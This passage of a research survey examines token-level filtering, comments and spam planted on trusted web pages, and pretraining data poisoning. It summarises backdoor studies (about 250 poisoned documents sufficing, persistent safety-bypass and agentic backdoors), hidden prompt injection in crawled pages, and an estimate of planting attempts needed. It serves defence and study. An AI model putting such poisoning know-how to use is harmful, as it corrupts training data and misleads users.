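The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

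Rathi and Radford's explanation is that removal makes the task easy, because the model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't, which requires no understanding of medicine. In support, they found that small models trained with token filtering could separate medical text from other text about as well as unfiltered models could, but were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

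In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that models refuse more precisely when they know the subject. They placed a special marker before hazardous sentences about biology and trained the model on those sentences as usual. In fine-tuning, the model learned to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The developer leaves the marker out when the public uses the model.

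With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 33 of 166 questions from a general virology test, compared with 97 after ordinary refusal training. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

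The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from everything else, and not knowing medicine was enough for that. Lee and colleagues' task required a finer distinction between dangerous biology and closely related ordinary virology, and removal had made that kind of distinction harder in the neurology test.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

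Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to test how much accuracy matters. Even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective, but adding more made less difference once the error rate was high. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens.

A weak classifier can still be useful if the developer lowers its threshold. The filter then catches nearly all the unwanted text but also removes a lot of good text. The good text that remains is enough for large models to learn most of what they lost, although their performance falls somewhat in every subject.

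The classifier can also be trained on fairly crude labels. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of the text it came from. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse as filters. In another test, a small classifier labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the small one that labelled its data, but a larger document classifier did not.

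This is encouraging for spam filtering, because spam labels are much easier to collect for lines or comments than for single tokens. But random flips are an easy test because they spread errors evenly, so most of a passage still gets the right label. A spam classifier would make systematic errors, such as missing every token in fluent spam comments.

### Rho-1 and choosing tokens by loss

Before token selection was used to remove a subject, *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used it to make training more efficient. The paper found that when an already trained model continued training on mathematical web pages, loss clearly fell for only 26% of tokens. For 51%, loss started low and stayed low, and for the rest it stayed high or rose.

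Their method first trains a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text. It then computes an excess loss for each token:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

In each batch, the training loss includes only the tokens with the highest excess loss, the top 60% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and the top 70% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The other tokens stay in the context, so this is loss masking with a different way of choosing which tokens to mask.

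Suppose a technical term in the hospital page's advice has a loss of 6 in the current model and 2 in the reference model. Its excess loss is 4, so the model trains on it. A word in the gambling links might have a loss of 8 in the current model and 9 in the reference model, which has trained on even less spam. Its excess loss is −1, so the model doesn't train on it. A cookie notice that both models predict almost perfectly has an excess loss near zero, so training would probably skip that too.

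The visitor's comment would be much harder to exclude, because the method filters out text that is unusual or already learned, and a well-written false claim may be neither. The comment is ordinary English about medicine, so a reference model trained on good prose should predict it about as well as the advice. If the current model does not yet predict it well, the comment could even have a high excess loss.

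Lin and colleagues report that after 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the smaller model averaged 38.1% on nine tests when trained with token selection and 21.6% when trained without it. But the reference model had trained on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. When they trained the reference model only on the web pages themselves and scored tokens slightly differently, the average on a similar set of tests rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%. Most of the larger gain therefore probably came from steering training towards the curated examples, and only a small part from skipping noise.

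Later work has mostly applied token selection to fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) builds on the excess-loss approach. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) scores tokens on three qualities, including how new their information is, and masks low-scoring tokens. Fine-tuning data contains far less spam than the open web, so these papers add little evidence about mixed pages.

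### From medicine to spam

Unlike medicine, which has its own vocabulary, spam is defined by its purpose and can use the same words as the honest text around it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the differences between kinds of harm as an open question.

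Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents should also preserve more good text when the target is spam, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject. In the medical experiments, half the tokens that a document-level filter removed didn't need to be removed, and on the hospital page the share would be 90%. Token-level filtering only helps, though, if a classifier can find the bad tokens.

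The method can probably detect the gambling links, because they have a distinctive vocabulary, much as medicine does, and an autoencoder trained on web text is likely to have features for gambling and advertising. Using context from both sides of a token should also help it detect a casino link in the middle of a paragraph about dressings.

The drug comment would be harder to detect because its words would activate the same medical features as the advice. A feature for promotional language might catch a clumsily written comment, but a careful writer could avoid activating it. As with the rule for the word "slot", the filter could miss the comment and still have a high F1.

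Lowering the threshold would also produce a larger share of false alarms than it did for medicine, because spam is rarer. Glarou and Jaggi's token classifier marked 9.2% of tokens as medical at the threshold with the best F1, while promotional text and spam made up only 2.23% of lines in FinerWeb-10BT. Many of the false alarms would be honest reviews and comments.

The 7,000-fold slowdown has no obvious equivalent for spam. It measures how poorly a model predicts a whole subject after nearly all text on that subject has been removed. Removing spam comments would still leave many legitimate pages that mention the drug, and the model should learn about the drug from those. The relevant test for spam filtering is whether the model repeats one false claim, which an average loss over thousands of medical papers can't show.

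The refusal result probably doesn't carry over to spam either. It apparently depends on the model having had almost no training on the forbidden tokens, but ordinary pages contain "slot", "bonus" and the names of drugs. Rathi and Radford make the same point about toxic text, whose words also occur in harmless contexts.

### Evidence from toxic text

Toxic text resembles spam more than medical text does, because its manner makes it toxic rather than its subject. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested loss masking on toxic text in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion training tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They then masked the loss on sentences that a classifier scored as definitely or possibly toxic.

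The resulting model produced much less toxic text than one trained normally on the same documents. It was also better at recognising toxic comments, so masking did not prevent it from learning what they look like. Masking could be useful for spam too, because a model may later have to process web pages that contain it.

A stronger version of masking penalises the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability. This made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for plain masking. Spam shares even more of its language with ordinary text than toxic text does, so penalising spam tokens would probably do similar damage.

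Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how masking could go wrong on the drug comment. They fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. When asked about the authors by name, the model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal training. But it still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 3.5% before fine-tuning, because it had learned to connect the facts with names it had never been trained to produce.

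If a filter masked only the brand name in the visitor's comment and left the rest, "cleared up my infection in two days", the model could learn to attach that claim to the brand and repeat it when a patient asks about the drug. To prevent this, the mask would have to cover the whole comment. If the filter caught only the name, removing it would be somewhat safer than masking it, because the claim would then follow a placeholder instead of the brand.

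Masking and removal may differ less for the gambling links than they did for medicine. The links barely help predict the next line of wound advice, so training is unlikely to produce a detailed representation of them. The advice doesn't depend on the links either, so replacing them with placeholders should do little harm to the context. None of these studies tested this on pages with planted spam or checked whether the trained model repeated the spam's claims.

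## Whether text planted in trusted pages survives, and what it does to a model

Poisoning means placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. A comment planted on a trusted page for this purpose must stay up until a crawler copies the page, survive extraction and filtering, and still affect the model after it has trained on a huge amount of other text. Researchers have measured several of these steps separately, but no study follows a planted comment from a live page to a model's answers.

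### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave the first practical demonstration that outsiders could.

Carlini and colleagues' first method targets image collections that developers share as lists of captions and web addresses, from which users download the images themselves. Some of the domains had expired, so a stranger could buy one and put a different image at the old address. For each of ten collections, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images. They also trained an image model on a private copy of a collection in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total), and the model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They searched for signs that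 anyone had already used this method and found none.

The second method targets Wikipedia, which developers train on using periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues studied the public edit history and estimated that about 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English edition would have ended up in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and bans and editing limits would lower the figure in practice. Of 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

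Both problems have fairly clear remedies. For the image collections, the maintainer can publish a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, and downloaders can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the ten collections have since adopted this. However, the check can discard much of a collection. In an older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched, presumably because many sites had resized or re-encoded their images. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors could correct it. They estimated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%.

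Neither remedy works for ordinary web pages. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors who check its copies. A legitimate page can also change completely from one month to the next. Carlini and colleagues left this problem open.

### False pages that Common Crawl has already stored

Since then, deliberately misleading text has turned up in real crawls. Some opponents of AI run software that serves crawlers nonsense or false information. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three of these tools. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain generates technical text and code with deliberate errors.

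Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of this kind from three sites in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. The researchers also searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two 2025 crawls and found one page from a Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages of the maze in those two crawls, and a reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3% of such pages, so we would expect about one to remain.

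The researchers also ran newly collected or generated text through reproductions of three pipelines. The table shows how much of each kind survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, technical text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, text imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Random Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived filtering at a higher rate than random pages in two of the three pipelines, partly because only 28.1% of the random pages were in English. Three people checked a sample of its text by hand and found false claims, faulty logic or similar errors in 69.6% of the documents, but these errors apparently didn't affect the filtering. FineWeb's filters kept even less of a sample of real technical documentation, only 0.3%, so they were removing text because of its format.

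These were whole pages on sites whose operators set out to mislead crawlers. A blocklist can remove such a site without losing useful text, provided somebody knows about the site. Comments on a trusted page are harder to filter because the rest of the page is worth keeping. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also did not train any models on the text it collected.

### How many planted comments would reach a training set

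Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the step before:

P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep it)

To estimate the first probability, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for comment sections. For the other two, they replaced the existing comments in stored copies of the pages with test comments, which averaged 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse and applied the rules and quality classifier that Olmo 3's developers used. The last column of this table is the running product of the probabilities.

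| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| General rules keep the page | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language rules keep the page | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The quality classifier keeps the page | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filtering steps together keep 5.5% of the comments that survive extraction, and the inclusion probability is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

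Graf and colleagues tested posting only on copies of blog software on their own computers, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The estimate therefore does not account for moderators and spam filters, which would remove some planted comments before a crawler arrived.

The 3.4% also includes pages that require an account to post. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without one. Applying that share would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. This correction is rough because the page totals in that count don't match those in the main analysis, and because an account requirement slows attackers down but may not keep them out.

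Duplicate removal made no difference in this test, but it probably has more effect in a real pipeline. The test used only 200 files from one crawl, too small a sample to contain many copies. On a full collection, duplicate removal would delete many copies of a page with a planted comment, but it would usually leave one.

The result also comes from a single pipeline. Li and colleagues found that different extractors lead to quite different sets of pages, so another extractor could change which comments survive and which pages carry them. The range from 0.1% to 50.8% for Poison Fountain's text suggests that the choice of filters matters even more.

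### Why the risk is higher on a good page

The 0.13% is an average over crawled pages of every kind, so it understates the risk for a trusted page. The last three steps in the table apply to the whole page, and a short comment barely changes the outcome because most of the tests average over the page. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% survived filtering, close to the 5.5% for planted ones. Most of the loss therefore occurs because few web pages pass the filters. Many of the rejected pages were probably too short or not in English.

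The invented hospital page is in English, and its advice is good and well written. If these qualities guarantee that the page passes the filters, and extraction treats its comment section like the average one, the visitor's comment about the drug brand has a 71.9% chance of reaching the training set. That is more than 500 times the average for a crawled page.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. They conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of a finished collection, which is far smaller.

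A fairer comparison would look worse for developers. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, and every one of them had a planted comment, such comments would be on about 2.4% of the finished documents. But an attacker would have to post on about 75 million of the 2.2 billion pages in the November 2026 crawl, or 3.4%, to achieve this. No plausible campaign is that large, so developers can't use either version of the comparison to estimate how much planted text to expect.

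The number of surviving comments is more informative than their share. To get n planted pages into the training set, an attacker needs about n/p attempts, where p is the inclusion probability. For 250 pages and a p of 0.13%, that is roughly 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen crawled pages. Most of those would fail only because the page has no comment section, and only about 6,300 would be on pages that have one. Automated spammers could plausibly make either number of attempts, although moderation would raise both.

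### Advertisements and rewriting

Programmatic advertisements, which automated networks place on pages, also let outsiders put content on sites they don't own, but Graf and colleagues found that they don't work as a way to get text into training data. A page's HTML typically holds only an empty slot and a script for the advertisement, which the browser fetches when someone opens the page. Common Crawl stores the HTML without running scripts. Of more than a million advertising units on 330,567 stored pages, 92.9% were empty slots, and none contained a text advertisement.

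Running the scripts didn't help much. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 75.9% of the ad units put the ad in a separate frame, which isn't part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but in the examples they inspected, it came from the advertising platform or stray code, not from an advertiser.

This reassuring result covers only advertisements that a network places automatically. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles, affiliate links and other promotions that publishers place themselves. A casino review in a rented section of a medical site is ordinary text in the page's HTML, so a crawler can copy it like any other article.

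Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text by having GPT-4o mini rephrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Planted strings of random characters survived on only 1.2% of pages and mechanically repeated questions on 1.0%, but claims that one brand is better than another survived on 65.3%.

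One would expect this from a model told to preserve a passage's meaning. Rewriting may even make a false claim harder to deal with later. A visitor's informal opinion could come out in encyclopaedic prose, without the name or date that marked it as a comment. Each copy would also be worded slightly differently, so duplicate removal might no longer detect a campaign. Neither effect has been measured yet.

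### Text that human readers can't see

Intruders had hidden the gambling text on most of the hacked Indonesian pages, so visitors often saw nothing wrong, but an extractor may still copy it. A browser applies a page's style rules to determine which text to display, a process called rendering. Rendering billions of pages would take a lot of computing power. It is also often impossible, because archives such as Common Crawl typically store HTML without the separate stylesheets that contain many of these rules (*Dripper*, 2025).

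According to the documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the mode that selects a page's main content removes invisible elements only where it can detect them without rendering the page. It can presumably recognise an element whose own HTML marks it as hidden. If the instruction to hide the text is in a separate stylesheet, the extractor can't distinguish the hidden text from any other paragraph.

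Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often web pages contain hidden instructions to AI systems. These instructions usually target an assistant that reads the page for a user, but a crawler copies them too. The researchers confirmed 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages, out of 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl.

Most of these instructions would probably never enter a training set. Across the full dataset, which also included two smaller sources, about 70% were in parts of a page or server response that browsers don't display, such as code comments, metadata and technical headers. Ordinary text extraction discards these parts. The other 30% were in the body of the page, and an extractor could copy them even though many site owners had hidden them with styling.

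Visitors' posts accounted for only 1.8% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, or 220 instructions on 127 pages. The sites' own operators had written 80.6%, and 17.6% came from material such as job postings on other companies' platforms. However, the search relied on 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, so it would not have found the gambling links or the drug comment, which contain no instructions to a model.

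Google reported in April 2026 that a similar scan had found invisible instructions on live pages, including some intended to make AI assistants promote a particular business. Cases Google considered malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it published no totals and described most attempts as unsophisticated.

Hidden text therefore exists in the crawls, and common extractors can't reliably exclude it. Both scans covered only crawled pages, so the share that reaches finished training sets is unknown. The 346 hacked pages from the Indonesian survey would make a good test, because the researchers recorded how intruders hid the text on each one.

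### Training models on planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of surviving text by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained a small amount of planted material. The planted material favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing.

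The test compares two versions of the same answer, one favouring the planted brand and one with the names swapped. The score is how strongly the model prefers the first version, so 50% means no preference. Graf and colleagues tested each model after pretraining, when it is called a base model, and again after instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers. The instruction-tuning data contained no planted text. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over the three brand pairs:

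| Planted share of training tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% (+11.2) | 53.6% (+2.3) |
| 0.01% | 71.2% (+18.7) | 54.6% (+3.3) |
| 0.1% | 71.5% (+19.0) | 54.0% (+2.6) |

Planted text shifted the base model even at 0.001% of the training tokens, and raising the share a hundredfold, to 0.1%, less than doubled the shift. The reason is probably repetition. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens. If each question with its answer takes 50 tokens, that is around 10,000 short texts, and each of the 40 questions appeared about 260 times. At 0.1%, each would have appeared about 26,000 times, and the model would have had nothing left to learn from most of those repeats.

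At the lowest share, larger base models seemed more susceptible. The shift rose from 3.0 points for the smallest model to 11.2 for the largest. But larger models also trained on more text, so the same share meant more planted texts. The smallest model trained on an estimated 500 of them, a twentieth as many as the largest. The experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the number of planted texts.

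Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, especially in larger models. At the highest share, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14%. The remaining shifts of 2 or 3 points are small enough to be noise, because Graf and colleagues report no repeated runs and used only 20 test questions per brand pair. Still, some of the effect is probably real, because all 15 tuned models, covering five sizes and three shares, leaned further towards the planted brand than the clean model of the same size.

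These results come from planted text formatted as a labelled chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Graf and colleagues also tested plain questions and answers without labels, which are closer to an ordinary comment. At a share of 0.1%, this text shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but after instruction tuning the difference from the clean model was −0.3 points. There is therefore little evidence that comment-like text has a lasting effect at this size, even with far more planted text than a real campaign would probably achieve.

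The test measured which answer the model assigns a higher probability, and didn't have the model write its own answer. A model might assign a slightly higher probability to one brand and still give a patient a balanced reply.

### Whole documents and short passages

Other studies have found stronger or more persistent effects, mostly with whole planted documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

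This changed how researchers think about the risk. A fixed number of poisoned documents gets no harder to place as the rest of the training set grows. If poisoning instead required a fixed share of the data, an attacker would have to plant more text in larger training sets. For example, 0.001% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens is 59 million tokens, or more than a million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used.

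It's doubtful that 250 planted comments would have the same effect as 250 poisoned documents, because most of the text on a page with a planted comment is unrelated to the attack. A backdoor's trigger is also usually a string that hardly occurs elsewhere, so little else in the training data contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas honest pages about a drug can contradict a planted claim that it works best. The number of comments needed to change a model's belief would probably grow with the amount of honest text on the subject, although no study has tested this directly.

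Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, studied whether planted behaviour lasts. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and tried four attacks, which aimed to change the model's beliefs, make it produce nonsense, bypass its safety training or reveal its instructions. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, three of the four attacks still had measurable effects after normal chat and safety training. The nonsense attack needed only 0.001%. The planted text was chat transcripts, which don't resemble web page comments.

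In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted whole documents that made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data. They found that the effect survived later training on clean data and grew with model size.

Brand preferences showed the opposite trend, fading more in larger models. This may be because the two behaviours appear in different contexts. Clean training data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so later training has few chances to change the model's response to it. A general preference between two carmakers can affect ordinary answers, and instruction tuning changes how the model writes those. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also used different measures and different amounts of later training.

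In the work closest to the hospital example, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a public training set with generated articles containing medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated more medical errors than clean models but did as well on common medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

All of these studies planted whole documents, such as articles and transcripts. Graf and colleagues came closest to testing planted comments because their texts were only a few sentences long, but they apparently added them to the training data as separate documents. Nobody has yet trained a model on sound pages that each contain one false passage. The rest of the page might dilute the false passage, or it might make it more persuasive by associating it with a reliable source.

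### Defences

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the data pipeline but did not test them. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, which separates visitors' comments from the main text, then removes the comments or filters them more strictly.

Removing comments wouldn't require new software, because Resiliparse and Trafilatura both have a setting for it. On the hospital page, either program would remove the drug recommendation as long as it recognised the comment section. That is much easier than recognising a false claim in good English, which most of the other methods can't do. The gambling links would stay, because the intruder put them in the page itself.

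Removing comments also discards honest ones. On forums and question-and-answer sites, visitors' posts are the main content, and DataComp-LM even used popular Reddit answers as examples of good text. A developer could keep posts on those sites and remove comments under articles, where they usually add less. Applying a separate quality filter to comments would keep more text, but it would mainly remove the badly written ones and would probably let the fluent drug comment through.

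The second proposal, provenance-aware filtering, uses information about where text comes from. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept posts from people without accounts. Weighting whole pages this way repeats the basic problem of document-level filters, since the hospital's advice would lose weight because of a comment form that perhaps nobody had abused. It would make more sense to treat the form as a sign that the page needs editing and leave the weight of the rest unchanged.

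Provenance is more useful against sites that contain only false text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends watching for public announcements of such sites, because Reddit posts had disclosed all three sites whose output it traced in Common Crawl. A list built from these announcements would miss some sites. The researchers found another 4,353 stored documents from two hosts that no post in their data had mentioned, both run by Iocaine's developer.

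The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag visitors' text that has appeared since the previous crawl. This should also work well against hacked links, because the gambling text on many of the Indonesian pages appeared and disappeared over time. A developer who kept only lines that appear in several monthly copies would remove much of that spam. The method requires processing several crawls instead of one, and it would delay or discard new articles, which have no earlier copy.

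Waiting before accepting new text is less suited to comments. Honest comments are also new when they first appear, and a planted one may stay on a neglected blog for years. After a few crawls, it has as long a history as the article above it. Waiting works for Wikipedia because editors use the time to find bad edits, but it doesn't help on a page that nobody moderates.

Carlini and colleagues also mention the possibility of trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. They had pairs of images and captions in mind. With comments, a spam campaign could fake this agreement by posting the same claim on many sites. Duplicate removal deletes repeated text, so a pipeline that used both methods would need to tell independent sources from copies.

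Website operators can also reduce planted text by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post, and moderating comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of pages with comments used WordPress, so safer default settings in WordPress could protect a large part of the web.

Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text online are more exposed to planted text, because a campaign of the same size makes up a larger share of the training data. Developers working in those languages have the most reason to remove comments, but they also have the least text to spare.

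## What mixed pages teach a model about its sources

Planted text can change a model's answers about a drug or a brand, and it could also change how much weight the model gives to everything else from the same website. Source calibration is how well the weight a model gives a source matches that source's reliability. A well-calibrated model would give more weight to a hospital's advice about wounds than to an anonymous comment on the same subject.

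This trust can affect a model at two points. During training, the model may learn claims from some sources more readily than from others. When a user's question comes with search results, the model may shift its answer more towards a claim from a reliable source than towards one from a less reliable source. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, with quite different results.

### Cues that tell sources apart

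Developers don't normally tell a model which sources are reliable, so it would have to learn this while training to predict text. The most obvious cue is the web address, but pipelines usually discard it when they reduce a page to plain text. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about a document's origin in pretraining. Most of the benefit probably came from the address, which often shows the outlet and its country.

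Plain text retains a page's writing style. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on conflicting versions of the same facts, written in ten styles. The models tended to prefer the versions that looked like textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports or Wikipedia articles. This preference helps when formal writing is more accurate, but anyone can imitate a formal style.

Citations show which claims have outside support, and agreement between documents is also a cue. If a site's claims keep matching other pages, a model that treats those claims as true will predict the other pages better.

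The text around a claim may also matter. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. They had Llama 3 8B complete simple sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the correct answer was less than a quarter as probable as after two true ones.

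Their evidence that real pages follow this pattern is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a bank did not fail would count as false.

It's also unclear which cues real models use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how many documents in several public training sets contained both a news outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the outlets, so models probably don't learn their preferences from anything as simple as that pairing.

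### Learning to rely on a tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to absorb more from a reliable source. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a made-up alias. Some documents were questions and answers about an alias, and others were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra.

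Each definition carried one of two random six-character tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently.

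The effect was small but held up across 20 repeated runs. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

In another version of the experiment, the one closest to a mixed page, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the tags correctly showed whether a definition was accurate. The model relied on the tags more when they were right more often. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers.

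At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though other training documents contradicted the false ones. A model could plausibly also absorb a false comment more readily when it appears on a site that is nearly always right. However, the experiment used artificial data with a tag attached directly to each statement, and the researchers list a test on real training data as future work.

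Developers can train a model to believe tagged text strongly. A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), measured belief in new false facts placed inside a special tag in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09. Belief rose to 0.65 after training on 100 tagged facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained models had learned to believe whatever was in the tag, and they had no independent way to check who had written it.

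### How injected text borrows a site's reputation

A span that an intruder or visitor adds to a trusted page has the same address as the rest of the page and sits among the same sound text. If a model judges a site by the average accuracy of its claims, its estimate is:

r = (1 − q) × r_own + q × r_injected

Here r_own is the accuracy of the site's own claims, r_injected is the accuracy of the injected claims, and q is the injected share of all claims on the site. Suppose the hospital's own claims are right 98% of the time, injected claims are right 40% of the time, and 2% of the claims on the site are injected. The estimate is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.968, or about 97%.

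Trust in the hospital falls by only about one percentage point, while trust in the injected claims rises by 57. With so little injected text, the main danger is that the model will learn to treat the comment as true. Trust in the hospital would fall noticeably only if injected text made up a large share of the site's training text, as it might on a university subdomain full of gambling pages.

A real model can judge text by more than a site-wide average. It may learn that text under the heading "Comments" is less reliable than the article above it, or that casino links don't belong on a page about wound care. The gambling links should therefore gain less credibility from the site than the fluent comment about a drug brand does.

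No study appears to have directly tested how spam inside authoritative pages affects a model's reliance on those sources. Conclusions about hacked pages and planted comments are therefore inferences from experiments with artificial tags, separate junk documents and claims in prompts.

### Junk data and stored knowledge

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how strongly junk text interferes with learning facts. They trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits each model stored per parameter. A model that saw each fact 100 times during training stored about 1 bit per parameter, and one that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2.

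The researchers then mixed useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. Most of the junk was as true as the useful text. It consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so many that the model rarely saw the same person twice and could learn almost nothing about them. In one variant, the junk covered only 1,000 people, so it was highly repetitive. In another, a special token marked the start of every useful biography.

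| Junk in the training data | Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 times and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Varied | 100 | As low as 1/20 |
| Varied | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Varied | 600 | About 2/3 |
| Varied | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Repetitive | 100 | 1 |
| Varied, with useful text marked | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Varied, with useful text marked | 300 | 1 |

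Adding the marker recovered most of the lost knowledge, although the model was given no explanation of what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can identify on their own which domains are worth learning from.

The results suggest that some kinds of spam do more damage than others. A row of casino links copied across thousands of pages resembles the repetitive junk, so it may take up little of a model's capacity. Machine-written spam with new names and product details on every page is closer to the varied junk.

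The marker would be less precise on a mixed page. In the experiment it marked only useful text, while the hospital's address would cover 900 tokens of advice and 100 tokens of spam and comment. In a collection made up mostly of junk, the address is still a strong signal, so it would probably help a model store the advice, but it would also mark the drug comment as worth storing.

### Training with web addresses

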